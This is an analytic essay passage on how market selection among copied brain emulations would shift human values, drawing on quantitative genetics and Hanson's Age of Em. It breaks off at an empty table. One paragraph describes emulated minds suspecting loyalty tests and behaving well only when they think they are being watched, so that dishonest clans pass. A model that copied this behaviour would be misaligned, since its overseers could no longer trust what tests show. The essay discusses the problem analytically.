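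Real herds are finite, so their progress eventually stops. In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson calculated that, if selection on each gene is weak, the total gain will be about 2N times the gain in the first generation, where N is the effective number of parents. James (1971), in *The founder effect and response to artificial selection*, recovers the same result. With 50 parents, the breeder can expect about a hundred times the first gain. The total is this large because chance removes only a fraction of the variance in each generation, and the breeder can use what is left, as *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* explains. Even a small population can take a long time to reach its limit. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* puts the limit at around 90 generations for mice bred for longer shins, with only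 14 to 16 breeding pairs per generation.

Exact copies have no such multiplier. Biologists have studied selection while varying how freely genes separate from their neighbours, and copying is the extreme case, with no reshuffling. When Tourrette and Martin put the genes in their model on a chromosome, where neighbours tend to be inherited together, the gain per generation fell towards zero, although the total could still grow without limit. *Effect of manipulating recombination rates on response to selection* reports that in livestock programmes simulated over 40 generations, the response levelled off sooner when there was little reshuffling, and selection used up all the genetic variance.

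Copying does have one advantage over breeding, because it keeps a rare combination of traits intact. Firms could therefore start at the level of the best available human and stay there, while a breeder would start lower and might eventually go higher.

A further problem arises if the work keeps changing. *Failure of the fittest* (Hall, Forien and colleagues, 2026) models asexual organisms whose ideal trait moves at a steady speed. Every later member of the population descends from the fittest individual present, so if nobody is near the new ideal, all the descendants start from something worse, and the population shrinks much faster than older theory predicted. The population needed to keep an ideally suited individual grows exponentially with the square of the speed. Using the leading term of the paper's formula, a 50% increase in speed from one of the simulated settings multiplies that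 population by about 3,000.

These organisms vary a little at every birth, so a larger population contains more variety. A trillion unedited copies of Carla contain no more variety than one. But a firm can keep the scan of everyone it has stopped using, whereas an organism that dies out is gone, so selection among working emulations needn't reduce the variety in the archive. If the job changes in a way that suits Ana, the firm can bring her clan back from storage.

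### How far a value moves when employers select for output

Employers who care only about output can still change values, because selection on one trait shifts any other trait correlated with it. Breeders call this a correlated response. If a value has correlation r with productivity, and the chosen people average i standard deviations above the mean on productivity, they will average r × i standard deviations above the mean on the value.

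If Hanson's thousand templates are the 1,000 most productive of eight billion people, they are one in eight million, and the cut-off is about 5.16 standard deviations above the mean. The average productivity of those selected is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction of people selected, which is about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. A value that has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity therefore shifts by about 1.1 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.05 by about 0.3.

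Suppose the value is a preference for work over family life, and its correlation with productivity is 0.2. The average template would then prefer work more strongly than about 86% of humanity does. That is a big change in the average, but about 140 of the 1,000 templates would still care less about work, relative to family, than the average human. With a correlation of 0.05, the average template would be at about the 61st percentile, and nearly 400 templates would be below the human average. Both correlations are invented, and the real ones would have to come from studies of human workers.

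So many templates remain on the other side because selection for productivity hardly narrows the spread of the value. The fraction of the value's variance that is left is

1 − r² × i × (i − x)

With r at 0.2, this is about 96%. Selection has removed nearly all the differences in productivity that it could, but most of the variation in the value is unrelated to productivity. Selection for output alone would shift a value by three standard deviations only if the correlation were about 0.56. Employers could produce that shift more easily by selecting for the value directly, as Caplan expects them to, though they would lose some productivity.

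The calculation also applies to Bostrom's worker who cares about nothing but output. Even when two traits are closely related, the person who ranks highest on one seldom ranks highest on the other. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* estimates that in a group of 20 people, with a correlation of 0.25, the same person ranks highest on both only about 11% of the time, against 5% if the traits were unrelated. In a group of a million, it is close to impossible for one person to rank highest on both, even with a correlation of 0.95. The most productive human is therefore very unlikely to be the most devoted to work, though probably more devoted than average.

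Suppose the market goes further and one clan takes every job. If the winner is 6.4 standard deviations above the mean on productivity and the correlation is 0.2, we should expect her to be about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on the value. But she is one person, and people with her productivity vary around that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.98. With a correlation of 0.05, the expected shift is 0.3, and the chance variation between individuals is three times as large.

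### Where the normal curve may mislead

All of this assumes that employers can recognise productivity before they scan anybody. If they instead picked the top 1,000 people on a test that has a correlation of 0.5 with productivity, those people would average only about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, and the correlated value would shift half as far as with a perfect test. But their productivity would vary widely, and the best of them would probably be about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. Most of the missing shift would then happen after the scan, as employers discovered who that person was.

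Selection could still go far with a much smaller pool. Many people would be too old or would refuse a scan that destroys the brain. If that left only 80 million candidates, a hundredth of the original number, the top 1,000 would still average about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean.

A bigger worry is that the tail may be thicker than the normal curve's. Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias that this is true of most traits, so extreme people are more common and more extreme than the normal curve predicts. He adds that, averaged over eleven years, each of the five richest people on Earth was about 10% richer than the next, a much wider gap than his 3% for productivity. If the best workers differed that much in productivity, fewer clans would survive competition, and the winner could keep more unprofitable tastes and still win, perhaps taking an extra hour of leisure a day.

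Thick tails would also make the multiplication unreliable. If the top thousand were 20 standard deviations above the mean in output, a correlation of 0.2 would imply a shift of four standard deviations in the value, which I see no reason to believe. A correlation estimated from ordinary workers describes how the two traits are related near the middle, and the relationship could be weaker or stronger at the extreme. A liking for order may help a clerk up to a point and then get in the way. Or perhaps nobody reaches the very top of a field without being obsessed with it, in which case the most productive thousand would be far more alike in that respect than the normal model implies. No sample of ordinary workers includes enough extremely productive people to show how the traits are related among them.

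### What comes along with a whole mind

A firm that copies a devout tax accountant for her skill also copies her religion. Values can spread this way even if they are unrelated to productivity among humans in general, because in any small group two unrelated traits will be somewhat correlated by chance. For n people, the typical size of this correlation is 1/√(n − 1), which is about 0.33 for ten people and 0.03 for 1,000. The covariance in the Price equation is the same whether or not the correlation is due to chance. If the better workers among ten templates happen to be vegetarians, vegetarianism will spread through the emulated population just as if it made people work better.

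An accidental correlation would be larger than 0.2 more often than not with ten templates, but almost never with 1,000. Copying never removes such a correlation, though a firm could avoid it by scanning an equally able person who eats meat.

The founding group also limits which values are available. If a fraction p of humanity has a disposition, the chance that n random templates include at least one person who has it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a disposition that one person in 100 has, this is about 10% with ten templates, 63% with 100, and very nearly certain with 1,000. For one that only one person in 10,000 has, the chance is below 10% even with 1,000 templates. These odds apply to dispositions employers weren't looking for, since they would search for the ones they knew they wanted.

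James studied the same problem for genes. He found that a small founding group reduces later progress most when the useful variant is rare and subsequent selection is strong. Strong selection in a large population will almost always spread the variant if anyone has it, so the outcome depends mainly on whether any of the founders carried it. When selection is weak, the loss is modest and depends little on how rare the variant was.

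James also found that lines founded by very small groups can differ less from one another than lines founded by moderate-sized ones. If a variant has a frequency of 1%, nearly all tiny groups lack it and nearly all huge groups have it. Separately founded lines differ most when each starts from about 34 animals. Because each animal carries two copies of the gene, the equivalent for minds is about 69 templates. If several countries each built an emulation industry from 69 random people, roughly half the countries would include someone with a given one-in-100 disposition. If the disposition was very profitable, it would take over in those countries and be absent from the rest.

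### Counting templates when a few clans do most of the work

A count of clans can be misleading when their sizes differ. The effective number of templates corrects for this:

effective number = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where p₁ is the first clan's share of the population, p₂ the second's, and so on. A thousand clans of equal size have an effective number of 1,000. But if one clan does half of all the work and 999 others divide the rest equally, the effective number is only four. In a less lopsided economy the second clan might be half the size of the first, the third a third of its size, and so on down to the thousandth. The effective number would then be about 34. For Ana, Ben and Carla it falls from 3 at the start to 2.1 after ten rounds and to 1.03 after fifty.

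The formula shows how much the population's average still depends on chance. Even if selection ignores a value completely, the population's average on it will differ from humanity's, because the templates are particular people. If they are otherwise unrelated, the typical difference is one standard deviation divided by the square root of the effective number. That is about 0.03 standard deviations with 1,000 equal templates, 0.17 with an effective number of 34, and 0.3 with ten. Making more copies doesn't reduce the difference, because a trillion emulations descended in equal shares from ten people still amount to a sample of ten.

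With 1,000 equal templates, a correlation of only 0.05 between values and output moves the average value by about 0.3, far more than the 0.03 due to luck. If employers instead took only the ten most productive people in the world, selection would again move the average by about 0.3, but luck would typically move it by as much. In about one case in six, luck would outweigh selection and the average would shift in the opposite direction from the one selection favoured. Weak connections between values and output therefore matter only if many templates stay in use.

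In *Variations*, a chapter of his book, Hanson predicts that the top few clans will slowly gain a larger fraction of jobs and capital. He attributes this partly to new edits and to learning which clans suit which jobs, and partly to random drift in how much capital each clan owns. A clan that got rich by luck could finance more training and more copies, which would spread its founder's values.

### Separate jobs keep several templates in use

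If there were only one kind of job, selection among exact copies would end with one clan. But the best surgeon probably isn't the best tax lawyer. When each job goes to a different clan, wages adjust until none of these clans can gain by expanding into another's work. Selection then stops. It has removed only the differences between people who compete for the same job, and the remaining clans still differ in their values.

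The number of surviving clans depends on how often the same person is best at two jobs. The top person on one trait is rarely the top person on another, so different jobs should often have different winners. By the estimates in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, in a group of 193 people, abilities at two jobs would need a correlation of about 0.92 for the same person to have an even chance of being best at both. An employer might still use one clan for two jobs if she had already trained it, or if it was nearly as good as the best clan at the second job. But one clan could hardly win every job on ability alone unless the jobs were very similar.

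*What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes on an imagined society of clones, describes clans that settle over many lifetimes into the occupations that suit them, because employers can recruit and train members of a familiar clan cheaply and reliably. It also predicts that product variety would fall by orders of magnitude as firms seek economies of scale. Fewer products would probably mean fewer kinds of job and so fewer surviving clans. Hanson also expects less product variety, and he thinks emulations would discriminate against less common clans, which would make it harder for a small clan to survive on a slight advantage in a minor trade.

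Other parts of his scenario would keep more clans in use. He expects work teams to want diverse thinking styles, and he suggests that each social setting would include only one member of any clan, because two copies of one person in a group would complicate relationships. If workers insisted on that, a team of twenty would need twenty clans, even if the best clan could do all twenty jobs.

Suppose a hundred jobs employ equal numbers and a different clan wins each. The effective number is 100, and luck typically moves the average of an unselected value by 0.1 standard deviations. But within each job, every worker is copied from the same template, so nothing averages out. If copies of one surgeon do all the surgery, the whole profession shares her view of when a patient is too old to operate on, whether or not that view helped her win.

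Values can then change because customer demand changes. If ten clans each hold a tenth of the jobs and demand for surgery triples, the surgeon's clan goes from 10% of the workforce to 25%. Her religion and her taste in music spread with it, although she is no better at surgery than before.

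## Theory: how many rounds there would be and whether they reach equilibrium

Selection among exact copies stops when the best available clan holds each job. This takes time, and Hanson expects the whole era of emulations to last only a year or two. He infers this from the farming and industrial eras, which each brought faster growth than the era before, while roughly the same total number of people lived through each era. That is a short history to extrapolate from, but his figures let us estimate how many rounds of selection there would be.

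### Months, careers and hours

If the emulation economy doubles about once a month, as Hanson expects, it will double 12 to 24 times in an era of one to two years. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, however, he gives a looser estimate of one doubling every few months, or faster. At one doubling per quarter, the economy would double only eight times in two years.

A typical emulation runs at a thousand times human speed, so two calendar years would feel like 2,000 years to it. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson says that an emulation's mind becomes too fragile to compete with younger workers after about a subjective century. At that rate, two calendar years would fit 20 successive careers. His book allows a few centuries before retirement, which would mean ten careers or fewer.

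Most work would come in much smaller pieces. Many spurs, Hanson's term for short-lived copies, would each do a task that takes an hour of their time and 3.6 seconds of ours. One machine could run about 17.5 million such tasks in a row in two calendar years.

Any of these cycles is a selection round if employers use it to decide whom to copy next. The era could therefore have 20 rounds or nearly a million times as many.

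### How long one clan takes to replace another

Say a new clan has a share p of the workforce. Its odds are p/(1 − p), the number of its copies for each copy of anybody else. If everyone else multiplies by g in a round, the new clan multiplies by g(1 + s), where s is its selection advantage. The g cancels, so the odds grow by (1 + s) each round however fast the economy is growing. After n rounds,

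odds at the end = odds at the start × (1 + s)ⁿ

and so

n = ln(odds at the end ÷ odds at the start) / ln(1 + s)

A clan that starts with one worker in 1,000 must grow 999-fold relative to everyone else to hold half the jobs. This takes about 73 rounds at s = 0.1 and 10 at s = 1, where the clan doubles relative to everyone else each round. Growing from half the jobs to 99.9% takes the same number of rounds again.

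If the rounds are monthly doublings, 73 rounds would take about six years. Hanson's era would last only 24 rounds, and a clan with a 10% advantage would still have about 1% of the jobs at the end of it. The table shows how large an advantage a clan would need to go from one in 1,000 jobs to half of them within two years.

| If a round is | Calendar time | Rounds in two years | Advantage needed per round |
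|---|---|---|---|
| A career of 100 subjective years | 37 days | 20 | 41% |
| A doubling of the economy | 1 month | 24 | 33% |
| A trial of 20 subjective years | 7.3 days | 100 | 7% |
| Five subjective years of training | 1.8 days | 400 | 1.7% |
| A one-hour task | 3.6 seconds | 17.5 million | 0.00004% |

In the first two rows, most human values would probably still be common when the era ended, because few differences in temperament are likely to make a worker a third more productive.

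### Machines can change hands

This reassuring conclusion depends on each clan being able to buy hardware only with its own earnings. An ordinary clan then doubles in a month while a better one grows to 2.2 times its size, an advantage of 10% per doubling. But outside investors could give the best clan the use of all the new machines. When the economy doubles, half of all machines are new, so the best clan would go from one in 1,000 jobs to half of them in a single month. After four months it would have 94% of the jobs and after ten months 99.9%, even if no existing worker ever lost a machine.

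Employers needn't wait for new machines either, because they can delete one worker and run another on the same hardware. Bostrom points out that a copy of an emulation needs no time to grow up, and he thinks a population of them could double in days or less. With spurs, employers don't have to dismiss anyone. A firm can run 10,000 copies of Ben for a subjective hour, let them end as planned, and load 10,000 copies of Carla for the next hour, which changes the whole workforce in under four seconds of calendar time.

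If every hour were a true round of selection, almost any difference between clans would be enough for one to spread. A clan whose odds grew by one part in a million per task would go from holding one in 1,000 jobs to holding half of them in about 290 days.

Reassignment also changes what determines s. When clans live on their own earnings, s depends on how much more productive the better clan is, but when a manager can reassign machines, it depends on how quickly she moves the work. If she knows that Carla is 1% better than Ben, she can give Carla all the jobs today rather than 1% more each month. The slow growth of better clans is therefore a weak reason to expect unprofitable values to survive. What the manager doesn't yet know and whatever keeps her from replacing her current workers are stronger reasons.

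### What an employer would have to wait for

A manager could easily detect a small difference in hourly output between two clans. If output on hour-long tasks varies with a standard deviation of 30%, she would need about 14,000 tasks from each clan to have a good chance of detecting a 1% difference. One human worker would need seven years of full-time work to complete 14,000 tasks, but 14,000 copies running at 1,000 times human speed could complete them in parallel in 3.6 seconds.

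Testing many copies at once helps much less with traits that take years to appear. A clan may lose interest in the work after 15 years, or start to steal after being trusted for 20. Testing a thousand copies for a subjective week each will not reveal this. At a thousand times human speed, a trial of 20 subjective years takes about a calendar week, so about 100 such trials could be run in a row in two years.

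A firm could shorten the trial by running the emulation faster. Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. At that speed, a century-long trial would take 53 minutes, and the hardware would cost no more than for the same trial run slowly. But the worker would need colleagues and customers running at the same speed, or convincing imitations of them, and such a short trial couldn't include market conditions that arise later.

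Another problem with loyalty tests is that emulations may suspect them. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality, and to suspect a simulation and behave especially well when their situation is unusual. If so, a firm that stages a bribe will learn how each clan behaves when it thinks it may be under test, and a clan that would take a real bribe could pass. Selection would then favour suspicion as well as honesty, and the two are hard to separate unless real bribes are common enough to count.

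Training also takes time, but not much. The first templates would already be at peak productivity. Later ones would start young, and Hanson puts the subjective age of peak productivity at 50 or more in most jobs. Training a 20-year-old to age 50 would take 30 subjective years, or 11 calendar days, after which the firm could make as many copies as it wanted.

Existing relationships may slow replacement more. For the most common kinds of work, Hanson expects firms to create whole teams together and retire them together, with hardly any teams breaking up. A better accountant could not then replace the accountant in a working team and would have to wait until the firm set up the next one. If teams lasted a subjective century, the firm would set up a new team only 20 times in two years. Firms would also rely on the reputations of clans, and clans would buy shares in the firms where they work,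 so both would have a reason to continue an arrangement after a slightly better clan appears. A fixed contract of ten subjective years, however, would run out in less than four days.

These delays affect some values more than others. If a liking for gossip wastes two minutes of every hour, employers could discover it in the first days of the market and stop copying the workers who have it. A grudge against authority that leads to trouble only after 30 years might survive most of the era, or all of it if firms retire workers before the trouble starts.

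New edits would keep postponing equilibrium by changing the one the market was moving towards. In one illustrative case, developers find another thousand useful edits at an even rate over two years, or one every 17.5 hours. Cautious employers judge workers by trials lasting five subjective years, and each round of trials raises the ratio of a better type to the rest by 10%. That type then takes about 133 days to grow from one in 1,000 workers to half of them, and developers find about 180 more edits in that time.

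### When the ideal worker keeps changing

The jobs would change as well. Hanson told Rutt that our economy doubles about every 15 years, so 24 doublings would bring as much growth as 360 years at today's pace. A temperament that suited the jobs available in the first month might suit few of those available by the last.

Biologists study this problem with the moving-optimum model, which Michael Lynch and Russell Lande set out in 1993 and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch developed in 1995. The ideal value of some trait moves at a steady speed, and individuals leave fewer offspring the further they are from it. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain what follows. At first the population responds slowly and falls behind. The further behind it falls, the more strongly selection pulls it forward, until it moves as fast as the ideal and stays a constant distance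 behind. *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* gives Lynch and Lande's formula for that distance, which apart from its sign is

lag = k × V_S / V_G

Here k is how far the ideal moves in a round. V_S is the width of selection, which is large when selection against a poor fit is weak. V_G is the heritable variance, the part of the trait's variation that offspring inherit. *Evolution of Genetic Variability and the Advantage of Sex and Recombination* (Bürger 1999) gives a version for separate generations, in which the lag is longer by the distance the ideal moves in one generation.

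Suppose emulations vary in their liking for routine, measured in human standard deviations, and the ideal level rises by 0.05 standard deviations a round. If V_S is 9, a mind three standard deviations from the ideal gets about 61% as many copies as a perfect fit. If V_G is 1, the variance among ordinary humans, the average worker stays 0.45 standard deviations behind the ideal and gets about 1% fewer copies than a perfect fit. If V_G is 0.1, the lag is 4.5 standard deviations, and the average worker gets about a third as many copies as a perfect fit.

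The lag stays constant only if something renews the variance as fast as selection uses it up. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes do this in animals, but nothing does it in a fixed pool of clones. The size of each clan reflects every ideal it has faced since the start, so the largest clan is the one that best fits the average of all past ideals. That average moves only half as fast as the ideal, so the lag grows forever, even if the pool contains every possible temperament.

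A real pool of templates also has a limited range. The most routine-loving of 1,000 random templates would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the human mean, and the ideal would move past that person after 65 rounds. Until then, a firm that keeps an archive can stay close to the ideal by ignoring past success and loading whichever template currently fits best. The table shows how far the average worker would be behind the ideal in each case.

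| Round | Ideal | Variance constantly renewed | 1,000 clones, past winners multiply | 1,000 clones, best match from archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | about 0 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 1.4 | about 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.45 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.45 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Bürger's simulations show how much the renewal of variance matters. He compared populations of about 2,000 animals that had the same mutation rate and number of offspring but reproduced differently. Populations that freely reshuffled their genes could keep up with an ideal that moved by up to about 0.69 units a generation, while asexual populations could keep up with only 0.05. (A unit is the standard deviation of the part of the trait that isn't inherited.) When the ideal began to move, the variance of the reshuffling populations grew up to fourfold, while that of the asexual ones hardly grew. Even the asexual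 animals had mutations, which exact copies lack.

Making more copies is a poor substitute for heritable variance. *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* (Bürger and Krall, 2004) gives a formula in which the fastest change a population can survive is proportional to its heritable variance, but only to the square root of the logarithm of the number of offspring. By that formula, a population with a billion offspring per parent could survive change only 3.6 times as fast as one with five.

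The most recent estimate is that most species can't sustain change of more than about 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) bases this on simulations of about 120,000 populations with characteristics typical of wild ones. Only 5% kept up with the ideal for the full 240,000 generations, and those had about twice the usual supply of new variation from mutation.

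An emulation economy wouldn't need to last 240,000 rounds. If the ideal moves 0.05 standard deviations with each doubling of the economy, the pool of 1,000 still contains a nearly perfect match after two years. The ideal would have to move about 0.14 standard deviations per doubling to pass the most extreme template in that time. But these figures cover only one trait. If next month's work calls for someone who is one in a thousand for love of routine and also one in a thousand for boldness, and the two traits are unrelated, a pool of 1,000 almost certainly contains nobody suitable. Falling behind would also harm emulations less than it harms animals, because badly suited emulations keep their jobs until somebody finds a better worker, whereas a species that is too far from its ideal dies out.

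### Whether culture could adapt in time

Kopp and Matuszewski report that, in theory, when individuals can adjust within their own lifetimes, inherited traits don't have to change as fast to keep up with the environment. For emulations, the equivalent of this adjustment would be learning and culture.

Critics of Hanson's book often object that people with today's values would not do what he describes. For example, many of us would regard a scan that destroys the body as death, whatever happened to the copy. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson replies that people have accepted equally strange things before. Foragers would have rejected the property, inequality and war of farming societies, but people came to accept them within tens of thousands of years. Subsistence farmers might have been shocked by skyscrapers, promiscuity and 15 years of school, which people came to accept within a few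 centuries. A typical emulation would live through thousands of subjective years, which he thinks gives culture plenty of time to change.

Years may be the wrong unit, though, because cultures change partly as children grow up with new habits and the old die. Three centuries of industry saw about 12 human generations. Two thousand subjective years among emulations would hold 20 careers if each lasted a century, and about seven if each lasted three centuries. Hanson also expects most emulations to be past 50 in subjective age, and says brains grow inflexible with experience. Spurs, the short-lived copies that would do most of the work, end before they could pass anything on. So the 2,000 years may bring about as much cultural change as several hundred human years. That could still be enough, since the change from farming to industry took no longer.

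Eli Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, doubts that culture could adapt emulated minds to their new conditions. In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, he accepts that culture evolves quickly but argues that the inherited physiology of an emulated mind "evolves not at all". We already live in a world unlike the one that shaped our brains, but he thinks life without a body would be a much larger change and would almost certainly drive emulations mad. If all emulations would go mad, the era of emulations never starts. If nearly all would, the few who stay sane become the templates, and whatever protects them spreads to the whole population in the first round.

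Hanson has since become more worried about the quality of cultural change than about its speed. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he distinguishes practices that individuals can vary separately, such as technology and songs, from norms that associates have to share, such as rules of politeness. Shared norms improve mainly when whole cultures with bad norms shrink or fail and others replace them. He thinks this has become rare because today's cultures are few and similar, and wealth protects them from their mistakes. He also thinks their norms change quickly in directions that selection doesn't test, and he gives falling fertility as one result.

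He expects digital minds to change faster in every way, so he compares the speed of drift with the speed of selection rather than measuring either in years. If everything ran a thousand times faster, a culture would go through the same changes sooner. He expects selection to become stronger relative to drift, because at subsistence wages a culture with bad norms could fail through poverty or war, as cultures did several centuries ago. He is less sure how much cultures would vary. Cheap communication and crowded cities would push emulations towards a single world culture, but different groups might handle the change from human to digital life in different ways.

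In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that capitalism could shape the cultures of digital minds strongly enough to end cultural drift. He thinks this could be prevented if people who love digital minds protect them from the market, or if people who fear them make them keep human culture.

If a culture gains only by growing faster than its neighbours, selection between cultures would again have only 12 to 24 rounds, one for each doubling, which is too few for anything but large advantages to matter. The cultures of small groups could be an exception, because Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams at once, and a copied team would keep its jokes, its grudges and its ideas of a fair day's work. A firm with 500 teams could copy the best one 500 times, which no human employer can do. Hanson also expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, which would soon give firms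 new differences to select from. The norms of an entire city would be much harder to copy or replace.

### Changing in advance

Competition can change behaviour before anybody loses. If groups give up their pastimes once they foresee defeat, as Bostrom suggests, changes that would otherwise take a long time could happen at once. Hanson makes a similar argument about laws against scanning children. If a few places allow it and gain a large advantage, he expects the rest to allow it too before they are overtaken.

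Suppose two cities are equal, except that one closes its offices for long festivals and grows 10% less per doubling as a result. Its share of their joint economy would take between 10 and 11 doublings to fall from a half to a quarter. But its lenders can calculate this in the first month, and may charge the city more for a loan because its share will be shrinking as it repays. The city could then end the festivals before it has lost anything noticeable.

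This kind of change affects what people do more than what they want. The citizens who cancel their festivals still love them, and would bring them back if the pressure ended. The stock of minds changes in advance only when someone uses the forecast to decide whom to scan or copy, as Hanson's far-sighted investors would. Because anticipation depends on belief, citizens who wrongly think festivals are ruinous will give them up even though selection would not have eliminated the festivals.

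### What could end the era, and whether it would begin

Hanson's estimate that the era would last a year or two is uncertain, and the number of rounds depends on the era's length. If it lasted 20 years with monthly doublings, a clan would need an advantage of 3% per doubling to grow from one in 1,000 to half the population, compared with the 33% it would need in a two-year era. War, a political revolt, or neuroscience good enough to let engineers redesign minds could cut the era short.

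Artificial intelligence that does the same work more cheaply would end it too. Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, based on its past rate of progress. He had asked AI researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and the typical answer was 5 to 10%. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Rutt expected AI in 20 to 80 years and saw little point in emulations if AI came first, since they would be only slightly better than humans. Hanson replied that if emulations are best at a substantial share of tasks, his scenario still applies to those tasks.

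By late 2026, the order of arrival looks like Rutt's. AI systems already do professional work in programming and mathematics, while researchers have only partly emulated a fruit fly's brain. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a model that the company Eon Systems showed in March. The model has 139,255 simulated neurons, connected as in a real fly's brain, and it makes a simulated body walk and groom. It can't form memories because its connections never change. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

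Some of the excitement about flies is misleading. After researchers released a map of a male fly's nervous system in September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) examined how these demonstrations worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from the senses to movement.

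A human emulation that could not learn, like the Eon fly, would know only what its template knew and could never learn another job. Employers could choose among scanned templates, but could not train an emulation and copy the result.

Larger brains are much more expensive even to map. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust for the mouse, which has about 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and human checking would add $7–21 billion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost of mapping will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, and gives a budget of $100 billion for a human brain. At close to that price, there would be very few templates. A map is also not enough to make a brain work. The same summary names experimental data as the main obstacle,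 ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Their survey of the field does not cover whether an emulation would preserve anyone's personality, which is the most important question for a forecast about values.

If AI can do nearly all paid work before the first human emulation runs, there may be no rounds of selection. An emulation that costs more to run than an equally good AI gets no contracts, whatever its values. AI might also help neuroscientists understand the brain, which would shorten the period in which only crude edits are possible.

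The era could also be brief. Emulations might be the cheapest workers in some trade for only three months before AI takes it over. That would allow only three monthly doublings, in which a clan with a 10% advantage per doubling would grow from 0.10% of the jobs to 0.13%. But at a thousand times human speed, three months is 250 subjective years, enough for two million one-hour tasks in succession. Employers would have plenty of time to find the best available template and give it all the work, but much less to learn which clans stay loyal over a long career. Shared norms would also have little time to change.

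The 1,000-fold speedup also depends on cheap hardware. If the first emulations ran no faster than we do, they would experience only two years in two calendar years, too little to finish a career or even a long apprenticeship. The firm could still test thousands of copies at once, but a one-hour test would take an hour of calendar time.

Some customers might keep paying for emulations because they wanted a human mind, or a particular person. A widow might pay to talk to a copy of her husband, and a family firm might want its founder's judgement. The emulation's values are part of what these customers are buying. The widow would pay less for a copy that had been edited to be more diligent and less fond of her, so selection would tend to preserve such values.

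## Theory: which values selection acts on and how unused ones are lost

The widow pays for her emulated husband's fondness, so the fondness is part of what he produces. Most values aren't sold this way. Selection makes them more or less common only if they change how much work a mind does, what it costs to run, or what happens to its earnings.

### What a value does to output

An employer who chooses which workers to copy by their output will select for or against a love of music only if it affects that output. A violinist plays better because she loves music, so the employer will copy her more. A draughtsman who stops to listen for an hour each day loses an hour of drafting, so the employer will copy him less. A clerk may spend all her savings on concerts but never think about music at work, so the employer has no reason to treat her differently from a clerk who dislikes music. The same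 is true of a tax lawyer who plans to give up law for the piano if she gets rich, but never gets rich.

Hanson expects emulations to be more often married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and fond of early mornings than people today, because he thinks such people get more done. In *Ems Like Alters?*, which compares the copies in a clan to the several personalities some people report having in one body, he also expects emulations to adopt whatever moral attitudes most help their clan's productivity, including a casual attitude toward ending a copy's life if that helps most. Other values bring in orders without improving the work. Hanson expects emulations to flatter their bosses more and criticize them less, as people who gain power do today.

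Values that take time are harder to measure than they look, because emulations can change speed. Hanson expects emulations usually to run faster during leisure than at work. If an emulation listens to an hour of music at eight times its working speed, it is away from its colleagues for only seven and a half minutes. But hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, so the music costs as much as it would at working speed.

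Rest that makes up for the lost working time is not a disadvantage of this kind. In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson points to research on productive breaks. His Overcoming Bias post on the best workers puts these breaks at a little over six minutes an hour, so a clan that rests this much is no less competitive than one that never rests.

Whether selection acts on off-duty spending depends on who pays for new copies. Suppose two clerks do equally good work and each has $10 a day left after costs. One buys concert tickets and the other buys hardware to run another copy of herself. If clans can grow only out of their own earnings, the second clerk's clan grows faster, although their employer sees no difference between them. If outside investors will finance any copy that can repay them, both clans grow at the same rate and the love of concerts survives.

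Values that never affect behavior are the safest from selection. Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that evolution selects for beliefs and values that are "roughly behaviorally-equivalent" to wanting many descendants, and only in the environments where the selection took place. By this standard, a tax lawyer who works to buy a piano but never gets one is equivalent to one who simply wants to work. Bostrom mentions a similar outcome, in which people who value things besides work survive competition by suppressing those inclinations forever, so the inclinations would still exist but would do them little good.

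Employers might also look for values before anyone acts on them. Shulman suggests that they could put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and monitor the emulation software directly, to learn where a worker's loyalties lie. If a firm discovers the lawyer's plan and worries that she will leave, it will make fewer copies of her, even though she would never have carried out the plan. So an unused value escapes selection only if employers can't detect it or don't care about it.

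### When luck outweighs a small advantage

In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most molecular changes in evolution spread by chance, because they make no difference to survival. His colleague Tomoko Ohta extended this neutral theory in 1973 to changes that help or harm slightly. In her "nearly neutral" theory, a slightly harmful variant can spread by chance in a small population, but selection can remove it from a large one.

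The rough rule is that selection outweighs luck in the long run only if the selection advantage, s, is large compared with 1/N. N is the effective population size, the number of independently reproducing individuals that would produce as much random change as the real population does. (The effective number of templates, by contrast, measures how unequally the clans share the work.) For two clans that start with equal numbers, Kimura's mathematics gives

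chance that the better clan eventually replaces the other = 1/(1 + e^(−N × s))

N is closer to the number of independent decisions in a round than to the number of emulations, because copies don't reproduce independently. If a purchasing manager chooses Carla over Ben and orders a billion copies, all of them reflect one decision, and a bad choice affects them all. If N were the number of emulations, say a trillion, an advantage of one part in a billion would make the better clan's victory practically certain. The table gives the better clan's chance of winning if every decision fills the same number of jobs.

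| Independent decisions per round | Advantage of 0.01% | Advantage of 0.1% | Advantage of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
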